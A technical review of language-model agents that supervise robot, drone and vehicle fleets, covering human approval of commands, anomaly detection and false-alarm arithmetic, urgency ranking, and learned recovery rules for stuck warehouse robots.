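The group tested the commands on a simulated wind turbine inspection with a four-step plan and no faults. The model GPT-OSS issued exactly four commands and needed no corrections. Qwen2.5 issued 7.4 commands on average, 2.4 of them incorrect, and needed 3.4 human corrections. A third model, Llama3, did so badly that the group left its results out.

So the operator no longer has to compose commands but does have to check them, and the amount of checking depends heavily on the model. The number of corrections understates this work, because an operator who corrects nothing must still read four commands and decide that they are right. Ellis and colleagues did not measure how long this takes or the operator's workload, and they have not yet tested the component that diagnoses faults. Their results therefore cover only a mission that goes well, when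 a supervising agent has the least to do.

In their feasibility test, one simulated vehicle lacked the manipulator arm it needed for half of its mission. When given the mission's requirements from the database, GPT-OSS correctly reported in all five runs that the vehicle could do only part of the job. Without them it did so in two of five, and the models' usual error was to report that the vehicle was fully capable. An operator who sees only a confident proposal could easily approve it, so the screen should also show the facts behind it.

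Even then, people may stop checking properly. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a review of agents that run computer networks, lists fatigue, time pressure and automation bias (a tendency to accept whatever a machine suggests) among the ways approval can fail. It found no study devoted mainly to how people work with such an agent over a long period. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on software security, proposes a strict safeguard in which the person must reach a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation. That should discourage careless approval, but the operator must then repeat nearly the whole diagnosis. This makes little sense for a blocked aisle, where the aim is to save work, but it could be worthwhile for a suspected sensor fault.

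### Commanding machines through fixed tools

In the drone system that Iannoli and colleagues built, no one approves the agent's actions during the mission. A user describes the goal in ordinary language, and the agent reads the drones' positions and status and orders them to take off, fly somewhere or land. It works only through a fixed list of tools and writes no code for the drones.

Two kinds of check limit what the agent does. Software in front of each drone rejects badly formed commands, such as a take-off without a positive altitude, before they reach the drone. A separate controller detects three patterns that spoiled earlier runs: the agent assumes the task is complete without verifying it, repeats commands without progress, or tries to finish while drones are still flying or armed. The controller then adds an instruction to the model's input telling it to check again and complete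 the missing steps. This second check is weaker because the model may not follow the instruction.

The researchers tested six models with ten simulated drones in clear weather. In one task, the drones had to cover a rectangular area, and the agent had a planning tool to help. GLM 4.7 succeeded in every run, but GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 20%. It often got the drones to the right positions but then failed to land them and switch off their motors. In a harder task, the drones had to fly into a star formation along routes chosen to bring them close together. GPT-5.2 did best, succeeding in 60% of runs, but its ten runs included three collisions. In a third task, the agent had to collect readings from ground sensors and decide whether to water a field. GPT-5.2 collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%, because it tended to order watering when none was needed.

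These models date from around the start of 2026, so newer ones may well do better. The value of the run-time instructions is also uncertain. Iannoli's group says they made the system more robust but reports no runs without them.

Delegation on this scale removes almost all human work during a successful mission. Engineers still have to build and update the tools, and someone has to deal with the drones that a failed mission leaves in the air. A supervising agent for stopped warehouse robots would have an easier job, since each robot is already stationary and may need only one command.

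### Repairing a fleet of software workers

An agent can also change the instructions that a whole fleet follows. The clearest example involves software. *AlphaLab* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Morgan Stanley in which language-model workers write and run computing experiments. When more than 40% of recent experiments have failed, a supervisor reads the error logs, looks for a shared cause and adds a warning to a document that every worker reads. The system records each edit so that someone can reverse it.

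In one campaign, over 45% of the first 15 experiments failed because the workers passed data to the test program in the wrong form. After the supervisor added a note describing the correct form, the error rate fell below 10% within three experiments. Another campaign had a failure rate above 55% after a software library update removed some functions. The supervisor documented the replacements and later experiments avoided those errors, but the overall failure rate stayed at 55% because of memory and other problems. In a third case, a worker's earlier repair had broken the shared test code. The supervisor found and fixed the faulty line, but only after the failed experiments had used up the budget.

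These before-and-after accounts cover a few dozen experiments at most and have no comparison group. They still show why this kind of authority is attractive, since one repair can spare people from diagnosing the same fault in every worker.

The problems left to people are harder to spot. The supervisor's trigger counts failed experiments, so it misses those that finish with wrong results. When Hogan and colleagues reviewed results by hand, they found several suspiciously good scores, probably caused by information about the answers leaking into the inputs. They estimate that about one campaign in five would benefit from a person redirecting it, and suggest a brief human check every 15 to 20 experiments.

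A robot fleet could use the same idea by marking a blocked aisle on the map that all its robots share. But a wrong edit would also reach every robot, and any robot it stopped would block those behind it, whereas a failed experiment just wastes computer time. Trying each shared change on a few robots first would limit the damage.

### How much to delegate

Celi's group gives the best reason for limiting the agent to bounded assistance. If operators spend most of their time working out what has happened, a model that explains the situation can save much of that time without being able to make the situation worse directly. A person and the existing safety checks can still catch its mistakes before they affect the vehicle.

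Supporters of delegated action can reply that an agent that cannot act never removes a case from the queue. The operator still has to open it, understand the scene and answer. For a two-minute problem that comes up fifty times a day, much of the burden is the interruption. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) recommends high autonomy for work with many low-stakes decisions, where constant questions would wear people out. It also warns that users who have stopped paying attention may approve actions carelessly, which is a reason to ask them less often about small matters.

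*HMCF* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for delegation. In its simulations, teams of robots did household-style tasks, and each robot had a language-model agent that checked whether the robot could do its assigned part. When that agent disagreed with the one assigning the work, a person settled the matter by answering a single yes-or-no question. The teams completed 92% of tasks with both the person and the robots' checks, 88% with the checks alone, and 77% with neither, so most of the improvement came from the automatic checks. However, the person was an expert who always answered correctly, and Li and colleagues don't report how often the person had to answer.

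The two arguments conflict less once a fleet applies them to one type of failure at a time. Celi's caution suits an undersea vehicle, which people may be unable to reach or even contact when a remedy goes wrong, but it is excessive for a warehouse robot that has taken an unnecessary detour. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar distinction for supervised agents, whose actions need human approval unless someone can reverse them or a safeguard limits the harm. Under that rule, an agent could already reroute robots around blocked aisles without approval, with people reviewing a sample of the reroutes afterwards, but it would still need approval to respond to a sensor fault.

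Cautious fleet managers can have the agent propose remedies for a while and compare them with what operators do. If the agent makes no errors in 300 similar, independent cases, its error rate is probably below 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A fleet might have 300 blocked aisles within a week, but 300 sealed passages might take years, so managers would have no comparable evidence for letting the agent handle a sealed passage alone.

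## Detecting trouble and ranking machines for attention

An agent allowed to reroute a robot around a blocked aisle must first find out that the robot is stuck. Often the robot reports it. But a delivery robot about to roll into wet cement that looks like pavement will not report a problem, because its software has not detected one. Catching such cases requires checking every machine in the fleet, including the great majority that are fine. Running a large language model on every camera frame from thousands of machines would be slow and expensive.

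### A fast detector and a slow judge

In a common solution, a small program that needs little computing power checks every observation and flags anything unusual. A large language model then examines only what the program flags. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) developed this approach for drones and driverless cars in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*.

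Their fast detector doesn't assess danger. It measures how closely a scene resembles earlier, trouble-free ones. An object detector first lists what the camera shows, such as a traffic light on a truck. A small language model then turns the list into an embedding, a long row of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system already holds embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_N$ from ordinary operation. In the simplest version, the anomaly score of a new embedding $e$ is

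$$s(e) = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as they diverge, so the score is low if even one stored scene is a close match. The detector flags any scene that scores above a threshold, which Sinha and colleagues set so that about 95% of ordinary scenes score below it.

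A flag starts the slow stage, in which a large model reads a description of the scene and decides whether the machine can carry on or should take one of a few prepared ways out, such as landing in a field. While the model works, the motion controller makes only movements that keep those options open, which usually means slowing down. In 500 simulated drone flights, this controller always reached the landing area the model chose. A controller that planned ahead but did not account for the model's delay did so in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a way out only after detecting danger did so in 15%.

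The stages differ greatly in speed. On the drone's computer, the smallest embedding model took 0.028 seconds, while GPT-4, accessed over the network, took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason through to an answer. In simulated driving scenes based on documented failures, the smallest model caught 69% of anomalies and flagged 5% of normal scenes. A larger embedding model, which took 0.32 seconds, caught 95% with the same rate of false alarms. GPT-4 did worse than the larger model when asked directly for a verdict, catching 74% and flagging 19% of normal scenes. Current models would probably beat GPT-4, and the embedding results assumed a perfect list of the objects in view, which no real camera system provides.

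Comparing scenes with past ones can also mislead. Sinha and colleagues tried embeddings made directly from images, which worked well until they removed the test routes from the stored examples. False alarms then rose from 5% to 57%, because the detector reacted to the look of unfamiliar streets. Such a detector is likely to raise many false alarms when a fleet enters a new city. Embeddings made from text descriptions largely avoid this problem, since a street with cars and a crossing has much the same description anywhere.

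The system checks about ten observations a second, so even a 5% rate would produce an average of one flag every two seconds on an uneventful flight, and the slow model would rarely be idle.

### Later detectors

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, including Sinha, 2025) adapts the pattern to boats. After an alert, a model that reads images picks one short, cautious manoeuvre from a set that software has already checked, or keeps the boat in place. An operator on shore can take over with a joystick at any time. The team ran the whole chain once on a real vessel in a harbour. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds scored nearly as well on scene understanding as slower ones. A ten-second delay is tolerable on a slow boat, especially since research the paper cites on inland vessels suggests people need more than 20 seconds to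 take control.

Household robots may have less time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may cause the collision it is supposed to prevent. The monitor in *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) deals with this by sorting video frames into green, yellow and red. A red frame triggers an immediate response, and only yellow frames go to the slow model. A yellow or red frame also raises the camera's rate from one frame a second to five.

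The fast stage doesn't need a language model. One detector in the survey learns from successful runs how a robot and the objects it handles normally move, and signals a departure within a tenth of a second. *ReAP* (2026) notes that monitors built on large vision-language models need far more computation than light checks of this kind. Those models also have trouble with small visual differences between a successful task and a failed one.

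Another approach is to make the large model faster. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) ran a seven-billion-parameter model that judged a short stretch of driving video in about half a second. On clips from practice material for the British driving theory test, it caught 51 of 66 hazards but also flagged 84 of 180 normal cases. A more heavily compressed version flagged only 18 normal cases but caught just seven hazards. That version still had higher overall accuracy, 69% against 60%, because most of the cases were normal, so overall accuracy is a poor basis for choosing between the two.

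These detectors look for unusual scenes, but an unusual scene isn't necessarily trouble. For example, a stop sign printed on a billboard is a problem only if the car brakes for it. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares what the scene requires with what the car does. A model watches video that ends shortly before the outcome and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then receives a description of the car's actual motion and checks whether that motion is compatible with its prediction.

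On 235 computer-generated clips, the method caught 77% of the wrong actions and raised false alarms on 12% of the right ones. When asked for a verdict on the whole clip, the same model caught 54% and raised false alarms on 7%. A variant with hand-marked decision times caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are usually more dangerous. It took a median of 47 seconds per clip on a powerful data-centre processor, so for now it is better suited to reviewing recorded drives than to live alerts.

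### FleetAgent

Operators who receive several flags at once also need to know which to open first. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a cloud system built at Purdue University and Toyota InfoTech Labs, assesses what each car plans to do next and gives the operator an explanation and an urgency score.

Each car sends a message instead of video. The message contains data the driving software has already computed: the nearby lane lines, road boundaries and crossings; the position, heading and predicted path of each detected object; and the car's own planned path. A message takes 40.5 kilobytes, 625 times less than the raw camera images, which take about 25 megabytes.

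An encoder then turns each line or path into one embedding that a language model can take as input. A busy street can produce far more of these than the model needs, so the system scores each item by its relevance to the car's plan:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{(W_Q F_{\text{plan}})^{\top}(W_K F_i)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

F_plan is the embedding of the planned path, F_i is the embedding of item i, and d is a fixed number that keeps the scores in a convenient range. Training sets the matrices W_Q and W_K so that items that matter to the plan score high. The system keeps a fixed number of items, favouring those with the highest scores. If a car is about to turn left, for example, the system might keep the oncoming van and the crossing, and drop the parked vehicles behind the car. This selection cut the number of context items by 44% and made the model about 15% faster, with little change in the quality of its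 assessments.

The language model, an adapted version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then describes the scene, explains and evaluates the car's plan, and finally gives an urgency score from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means the plan is safe and efficient, 5 means it is safe but inefficient, and 10 means it creates an immediate safety problem. The explanation is meant to help an operator who switches to the car understand its situation quickly. Any instructions to the car go through the existing remote-assistance system.

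To train and test FleetAgent, Peng and colleagues made a dataset called VecEval from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. They paired street scenes with the path the human driver took, and in some cases with a flawed plan. The flawed plans substituted a different type of manoeuvre, such as accelerating where the driver had held a steady speed. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, drafted the explanations and urgency scores, and people checked and corrected them. VecEval has 12,754 training cases and 1,982 test cases.

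The table compares FleetAgent with its unadapted base model. An automated judge decided which explanations were acceptable. The working memory figures exclude the model, which takes up another 16 to 17 gigabytes.

| System and input | Message size | Response time | Working memory | Explanations accepted | Intervention failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, camera images | 25.3 MB | 12.6 s | 10.6 GB | 55.6% | 15.9% |
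| Base model, message written out as text | 40.5 kB | 8.6 s | 20.5 GB | 52.2% | 15.1% |
| FleetAgent, compact message | 40.5 kB | 4.4 s | 1.2 GB | 55.9% | 12.1% |

The savings in data and memory are the most convincing results. They matter because judging 3,000 cars every ten seconds means 300 judgments a second. That would keep about 1,300 processors busy if each handled one case at a time and took 4.4 seconds per case. Processing cases in batches would reduce that number, and FleetAgent's low memory use allows larger batches. Even without batching, a lightweight detector that passed on only 5% of the observations would reduce the number to about 66 processors.

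The failure rate is harder to interpret. If $s_i$ is the urgency that people assigned to case $i$ and $\hat{s}_i$ is the model's score, then

$$\text{IFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{s}_i < s_i \ \text{ or } \ \hat{s}_i > s_i + 2\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Any underestimate is a failure, while an overestimate is a failure only if it exceeds two points. The rule is stricter about underestimates because missing an urgent case usually does more harm than an unnecessary check. But the total still counts missed urgency and false alarms together. If one system underrates 12 dangerous plans in 100 cases and another overrates 12 harmless ones by more than two points, both have a failure rate of 12%, although the first could leave cars in danger and the second only wastes operators' time.

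The mix of test cases makes this worse. Of the 1,982 cases, 1,693 use the human driver's path and the other 289 use flawed plans. If people gave every human path a score from 0 to 2 and every flawed plan more than 2, a program that always answered 2 would fail only on the flawed plans. Its failure rate would be 14.6%, slightly lower than the text-fed base model's, even though it couldn't rank any car above another. The program's actual failure rate depends on how people's scores are distributed, which Peng and colleagues do not report. Separate rates for missed urgency and false alarms would show whether a model can pick out the urgent cases, as would the share of dangerous plans that reached the top of the queue.

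FleetAgent was also trained on VecEval, while the base model saw only a few examples in its prompt, so FleetAgent's lower failure rate could come from the training instead of the compact messages. Peng and colleagues say that the comparison between models is not controlled. They ran every test offline on recorded scenes, with no operators, so it is still unknown whether the scores or explanations would save anyone time.

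### Putting the queue in order

An urgency score based on the safety of a plan leaves out much of what matters in a control room. A car that has stopped across a junction may get a low score because its plan is harmless, but it holds up more traffic the longer it stays there. A score of 10, the most urgent, may come too late for an operator to help, because 4.4 seconds pass before anyone looks at the screen.

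Motional has proposed using more information about each car's situation to rank cars for its remote-assistance platform. Crashes and scenes with emergency vehicles would come first. An algorithm would also consider whether a passenger is aboard, how long the car has been stuck, and whether it is just in a traffic jam. Motional presents this as something AI could do and gives no results.

The ranking should also take account of expected handling time. Once anyone in danger has been helped, a standard scheduling rule is to take the remaining cases in order of harm per minute of waiting divided by handling time, highest first. Suppose a car in a junction causes 10 units of harm a minute and needs two minutes of help, while a car in a cycle lane causes 3 units a minute and needs 20 seconds. The ratios are 5 and 9, so the car in the cycle lane should go first. The total harm is then about 24 units,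 compared with 27 if the car in the junction goes first, as it would if cases were ranked by urgency alone.

### Avride's early-warning system

At least one company, Avride, already uses a vision-language model to watch a working fleet. It runs hundreds of delivery robots on city pavements and has connected what it calls a "VLM-watcher" to its remote-assistance team. Nefedov (2026), Avride's head of autonomous delivery, describes the system in *Context is king*.

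Every few seconds, an Avride robot blurs any faces and number plates in its camera view and sends a snapshot to the cloud. A model there describes the scene and tags it, using a detailed prompt that lists situations to look for, such as an active emergency or fresh roadworks. A critical tag alerts the remote team, and one of its human assistants can check the live video and make sure the robot keeps out of the way. The model does not steer the robot. Avride says on its website that its robots need no continuous oversight, though staff can take control in extraordinary situations.

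Emergency scenes are a reasonable target for detection. A writer in 1st Responder News expects delivery robots to become another obstacle for emergency crews, and says that Jersey City's fire department is preparing an orientation for its crews and is in contact with Avride's local manager.

Nefedov explains how the watcher works but publishes no performance measurements, such as the share of emergencies it catches, the number of false alarms or the time assistants spend on them. His claim that the system proved "exceptionally accurate" refers to its original job of picking out rare scenes worth saving as training data. Missing a few scenes in that job does little harm and may go unnoticed, but a missed scene in live use could leave a robot in the middle of a firefighting operation.

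In Nefedov's example, a robot gives way to a crew moving a patient on a stretcher while the watcher calls in an assistant. The robot was already doing the right thing, so the alert took some of the assistant's time without changing the outcome. Safety may justify this, but it is extra human work unless the watcher replaces people who would otherwise monitor the robots or prevents incidents that would take longer to resolve.

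Avride also continually tests new models so that it can switch to the best one. Switching can change which scenes trigger alerts. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), four models produced confidence scores for whether the same driving case was an anomaly. Three scores were between 5% and 10%, and the fourth was 90%. In another case, two scores were above 80% and two were 10% or less. Newer models may agree more often, but a company that changes models should still test the new one on stored scenes with known answers before trusting its alerts.

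### How small error rates become many alerts

A system checks for trouble far more often than trouble occurs. Suppose a model judges each of 3,000 vehicles every ten seconds, which makes 1.08 million judgments an hour. If it wrongly flags a vehicle in 0.1% of them, the control room gets 1,080 false alerts an hour.

Suppose also that 20 vehicles an hour need help and the model finds 18 of them, each with one alert. Then only 18 of the 1,098 alerts an hour, or 1.6%, are real. If each false alert takes 20 seconds to dismiss, the fleet needs six operators who do nothing else, and they may start dismissing real alerts too.

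The detectors in published tests have false-alert rates far above 0.1%. At the 12% that Adejumo and colleagues measured, the same fleet would produce about 130,000 false alerts an hour. Their clips were deliberately difficult, so ordinary streets should trigger fewer, but the rate would have to fall more than a hundredfold to reach 0.1%.

A test set with too many examples of trouble can hide how often a model raises false alarms. In a test on still photographs, Runwal and colleagues report that 83% of their model's alerts were correct, but 79% of the photographs showed damaged roads, and the model wrongly flagged 38% of the rest. If only one photograph in 1,000 showed damage, a model with the same error rates would be correct in about one alert in 800.

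Two stages help because their false-alarm rates multiply. If the fast detector flags 5% of normal scenes and the slow model wrongly confirms 10% of those, the combined rate is 0.5%, or 5,400 alerts an hour. Sinha and colleagues found roughly these 5% and 10% rates for their better embedding model and for GPT-4, though in separate tests. The detection rates multiply too, because the slow model never receives scenes the detector missed. If the first stage catches 95% of real trouble and the second confirms 89% of that, the system catches about 85%.

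Grouping repeated alerts from one vehicle into a single case can reduce the alerts further. So can persistence, which means waiting until the model has flagged the vehicle several times in a row. Runwal and colleagues recommend persistence but did not test it. How much each method helps depends on how often a false alarm repeats at the next judgment. The table starts with 1,080 false alerts an hour and requires two flags in a row for persistence.

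| Chance that a false alarm repeats | Cases after grouping | Cases after grouping and persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (errors are independent) | 1,079 | 1 |
| 50% | 540 | 270 |
| 80% | 216 | 173 |

If the errors are independent, persistence removes nearly all of them and grouping adds almost nothing. But a model that mistakes a mural for a road will probably make the same mistake ten seconds later, and then grouping accounts for most of the reduction and persistence adds little. Checking more often makes errors more likely to repeat. Runwal and colleagues' monitor is designed to judge five seconds of video once or twice a second, so consecutive judgments would share at least four-fifths of their footage.

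A fleet can also group alerts by location, so a mural that confuses 50 passing cars produces one case instead of 50. Grouping would also help with a real event such as the San Francisco power cut, when many cars had trouble for the same reason. But each car still needs its own place in the queue.

False-alarm rates are comparable only if researchers count false alarms the same way. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), on monitors for vision-language-action policies, counts a false alarm whenever the monitor fires at any point in a successful run. By that rule, a monitor that made 360 independent judgments in each hour-long run, with a 0.1% error rate per judgment, would raise a false alarm in 30% of successful runs. The paper also measures the average time to detection, but only for failures that the monitor detects, so a monitor that detects only obvious failures can appear fast.

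Requiring several flags in a row also delays every real alert. With a judgment every ten seconds, requiring two flags adds at least ten seconds, and requiring six adds at least 50. Short events can be missed altogether. If the model catches trouble in 77% of its judgments, and its misses are independent, a two-flag rule will catch just 59% of events that last for only two judgments. The model has 30 chances to flag a robot that is stuck for five minutes. A fleet could therefore require six flags in a row before reporting a robot stopped at the kerb, but report one heading towards a fire hose at the first flag.

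## Getting stuck vehicles and mobile robots moving again

A robot that has been stopped for a minute may be about to move off by itself, or it may need a different route or someone to move whatever is in front of it. The operator can't work out which from an alert that reports only the stop. The most detailed evidence on whether a language model can make this choice comes from two simulations, one of a warehouse robot and one of a car.

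### Why a robot freezes at an obstacle

Most mobile robots divide navigation between two programs. A route planner searches a map for the shortest way to the goal. A local controller, commonly a model predictive controller (MPC), follows that route and recalculates the best movements for the next few seconds several times a second. An MPC can steer around a box, but a long row of pallets missing from the map can leave the robot permanently stuck.

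Suppose the controller steers the robot as close as possible to a point 3 metres ahead, on the far side of the pallets. It plans 4 seconds ahead, the robot moves at 1 metre per second, and the row ends 6 metres to the side. Driving sideways for the full 4 seconds would leave the robot √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres from the point. Standing still leaves it 3 metres away, so the controller keeps it there, and the next calculation gives the same result. This is a local minimum, a position from which every small change makes things worse although a large one would help.

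*An MPC framework for efficient navigation of mobile robots in cluttered environments* (2025) illustrates the same trap and discusses earlier researchers' suggestion to penalise plans more heavily for ending away from the target. This works only if the controller plans far enough ahead to get past the obstacle and finds the best of all possible plans, which takes much more computation. Redesigning the controller can also help. In a simulation in *MPC-based motion planning for non-holonomic systems in non-convex domains* (2025), a two-wheeled robot got stuck in front of its target with a standard controller but reached it with a new one. Better controllers should therefore prevent some freezes that a supervising agent would otherwise have to handle.

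When a robot freezes, the right response depends on whether it has met a row of pallets, a pedestrian or a sealed passage. The controller computes a few seconds of movement and doesn't account for whether the obstacle is likely to move away. A supervisory layer above the controller should therefore choose between replanning, waiting and calling for help, based on how long the robot has been stopped, what it has already tried and whether another route exists.

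### Recoveries written by hand

Robots had supervisory layers long before language models. *The Marathon 2* (Macenski, Martín and colleagues, 2020) describes Navigation2, a free navigation system for many kinds of robot. If its planner or controller fails, the software clears obstacles from the robot's internal map in case they were sensor errors. If that doesn't help, it spins the robot and then waits for people to move. Two real robots drove 37.4 miles among students in 22.8 hours, with 168 recoveries and no collisions. They needed no direct assistance, although the researchers occasionally asked students to step off a spot the robot was trying to reach.

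A fixed recovery routine can be wrong for the situation. *Category Theory for Autonomous Robots* (2023) notes that when Navigation2 clears the planner's map, the change can spread to the map of a controller that was working properly.

Repeated attempts also fail often in the field. In *The STRANDS Project* (2016), robots in a security deployment and a care home responded to failed navigation by pausing and retrying, backing up, or asking people nearby for help. Of 1,700 such attempts in 2015, 707 worked, meaning the robot did not fail again within a minute or a metre of travel. Commanding higher motor speeds to free robots stuck on carpet worked in 16 of 263 attempts. One incident could involve several attempts, so the share of incidents the robots eventually recovered from was probably higher.

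A language model might choose better. *Foundation Models to the Rescue* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used one to help groups of connected robots that got stuck among obstacles before reaching their goals. The model appointed a leader and gave it waypoints, and a separate controller drove the robots. In complex environments, this got robots to their goals more often than grid-based planners did, and with less computing time. Model size also matters. In the simulations of *WayFinder*, the largest of three models had recovery rates of 48% to 78%, depending on the environment, compared with 26% to 60% for the smallest.

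### The Chalmers warehouse study

Calling a language model for every problem is slow and expensive, even when the model has answered the same question many times. Kristian Ceder, Kilian Freitag and Knut Åkesson of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tried to avoid this in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*. In their system, a language model supervises a simulated warehouse robot, and the answers it repeats become rules that the robot can use without calling the model.

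Every 2 seconds, software produces a status report of about forty fields covering the last 5 seconds. They include the robot's recent movement, the nearest obstacles, whether anything blocks the route, how often the controller has missed its deadlines, and which recoveries the robot has tried. The report gives evidence such as "time stopped" and leaves the verdict to whatever reads it. There are six failure modes:

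| Failure mode | Test |
|---|---|
| Stuck | Stopped for at least 4 seconds without an order to wait |
| Oscillation | At least four reversals of heading and less than 0.2 metres of progress in 5 seconds |
| Driving backwards | Reversing for at least 3 seconds |
| Collision | No gap left between the robot and an obstacle |
| Timeout | Too little time left to cover the remaining distance |
| Missed deadlines | At least ten late calculations in 12 seconds without an order to wait |

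The supervisor can order a new route, make the robot wait, turn it to face along its route, return it to a known route, call a human, or let it continue. It may call a human only if replanning has found no route or if an obstacle is still there after a wait. These choices change what the controller aims for, but they don't directly set the robot's speed or steering. The controller still treats every obstacle as a hard limit and remains responsible for avoiding pedestrians.

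The robot carries on while the model, GPT-6 Luna, generates an answer. A stopped robot can usually wait, unlike an arm that is losing its grip on an object.

### Turning the model's answers into rules

The researchers store the answers in a decision tree, a series of questions that leads to an action. The tree has 13 questions, and the first four are whether the robot is already under orders to wait, how long it has been stopped, what blocks the route and whether any route to the goal exists.

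Suppose a parked vehicle has stopped the robot for 4 seconds and the model answers "replan". The tree stores that answer for any robot that has no order to wait, has been stopped for at least 4 seconds and has a fixed obstacle ahead. Later the robot reaches a sealed passage, where replanning finds no route, and the model answers "call a human". The two answers conflict, so the tree adds the question about whether a route exists. From then on it answers "replan" if there is a route and "call a human" otherwise.

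The tree uses a rule only after the model has confirmed it in two separate episodes. From then on, the tree can apply it in about 6 millionths of a second. If the model contradicts a rule three times, the tree stops using it and sends those cases back to the model. The full method produced about 30 rules per run, few enough for a person to read before a fleet uses them.

After three recoveries without a metre of progress, a separate safeguard orders a new route or, where the conditions allow, calls a human. Ceder's group acknowledges that every replan resets the safeguard's count, even one that finds no route, so it won't stop a robot that keeps replanning at a sealed passage. Operators would need to fix this flaw before using the safeguard in a working fleet.

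Abaza, Staicu and Doicin tested a rules-first approach on two physical robot configurations in *A semantic autonomy framework for VLM-integrated indoor mobile robots* (2026). Their software uses fixed rules to match instructions to destinations, and calls a vision-language model only when the rules can't resolve an instruction. It made decisions as good as those from asking the model directly, with fewer model calls. But they tested it in only one building, and choosing a destination is a different problem from freeing a stuck robot.

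### How well the tree did

Every layout in the Chalmers study is a three-by-three grid of blocks with aisles between them. Software adds problems such as an unmapped wall, a narrow gate with a pedestrian in it, a sealed passage, or a broken-down vehicle that never moves. The supervisor handles a layout correctly if the robot reaches its goal or, when there is no way through, if the supervisor calls a human.

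The tree learned on 200 layouts. Ceder's group then switched off the model and further learning, and tested the tree on 20 held-out layouts where the controller alone always fails. Each step lasts 0.2 seconds.

| Supervisor | Layouts handled correctly, of 20 | Model calls per episode | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – |
| Hand-written rules | 18 | 0 | 288 |
| Language model alone | 16.3 | 24.6 | 259 |
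| Learned tree | 18.3 | 0 | 260 |

The model and tree figures are averages of three runs. The trees handled 18, 19 and 18 layouts correctly, so their lead over the rules comes from one layout in one run. On 100 further unseen layouts, the rules scored 95 and the trees averaged 94.7. The trees are therefore about as good as the hand-written rules.

The tree did better than the model it was trained from, perhaps partly because its decisions took effect sooner: at the next control cycle, rather than about 1.6 seconds after the report.

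During learning, calls to the language model fell from 1.8 per episode over the first 25 layouts to 0.1 over the last 25. A run of 200 layouts took 73 to 81 calls, which cost less than two US cents in total. The reduction saves computing, since these calls go to the model and not to an operator.

The tree reached the goal about a tenth sooner than the rules because it ordered a new route before the robot stopped at a wall. That advantage may not hold outside the simulation. The report checks the whole planned route against the simulator's true map, so the tree can react to a wall that a real robot would not yet have seen. The replan also uses a map that already contains the wall. A real robot would first have to get within sensor range, and might then see only part of the wall.

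Ceder's group considers it meaningful that the tree matched the rules, because the tree was not given the rules' decision logic. This is only partly convincing, since the model's prompt describes the failure tests and explains when each recovery applies, which is much of the same logic in prose. The group also argues that nobody can write rules in advance for every rare situation a physical robot will meet. This is probably true and is the best reason for keeping a model available, but the study doesn't test it, because all the layouts contain the kinds of problem the rules were written for.

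### Checking whether a recovery was needed

When a robot waits and then moves on, the wait may not have been necessary. Counterfactual replay tests whether a recovery was needed by running the same episode again without it.

Waymo used the idea earlier to study how safely its driving software performed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports simulations of what cars in the Phoenix area would have done in 2019 if the safety driver had not taken over. In more than 99.9% of cases, the simulated car made no contact with anything. Only a tiny fraction of the takeovers had anything to do with safety, so this result doesn't mean they were pointless. The simulations also depend on assumptions about how other people would have reacted. If a driver took over to stop the car braking for a pedestrian, for example, a simple replay might show the car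 behind running into it, although a real driver would probably have braked too. Schwall and colleagues call their simulations informative but not definitive.

The Chalmers simulator can repeat the same layout and pedestrians exactly. The software replaces one recovery with "continue", orders no other recovery for 50 steps, and then lets the hand-written rules take over. It compares the result with the original episode and gives the recovery one of four labels:

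- **Needed:** without it, the robot fails or arrives more than 10 steps later.
- **Unnecessary:** the robot arrives at about the same time.
- **Harmful:** the robot arrives more than 10 steps sooner without it, or succeeds where it originally failed.
- **Unclear:** the robot fails both times.

If the robot waited for a pedestrian and arrived at step 270, the wait would count as unnecessary if a rerun arrived at step 265, and as harmful if the rerun arrived at step 250. A recovery can therefore count as harmful for a delay of little more than 2 seconds. The tree retires a rule once ten of its recoveries have been judged unnecessary or harmful and hardly any have been judged needed. The model then gets those cases again, with a note that the rule was retired.

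The reruns can differ slightly from the original runs because the controller has a time limit and a busy computer can change its answer. The software ignores a label if the rerun drifted from the original before the recovery, which happened in 1% to 2% of cases. It also can't judge a wait that began when the robot was already standing still. When a second recovery follows within 50 steps, the rerun removes both, which can make the first look more necessary than it was.

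A language-model agent that does computer work may act differently each time, so a single rerun is weak evidence. In *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), Shah instead resamples one step of such an agent's run and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. Replay is harder in a real warehouse because people won't repeat their movements. It would need a realistic enough simulation, and Ceder's group has not yet tested whether replay still works under those conditions.

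### The pedestrian who was going to move anyway

When a pedestrian was on the route, the model's first response was to wait. A simpler check, which ran while the robot was driving, counted a recovery as good if the robot advanced at least a metre within 5 seconds of the end of the wait. Pedestrians usually walk on, so the waits almost always passed this check. The replays showed that most of them were unnecessary or delayed the robot.

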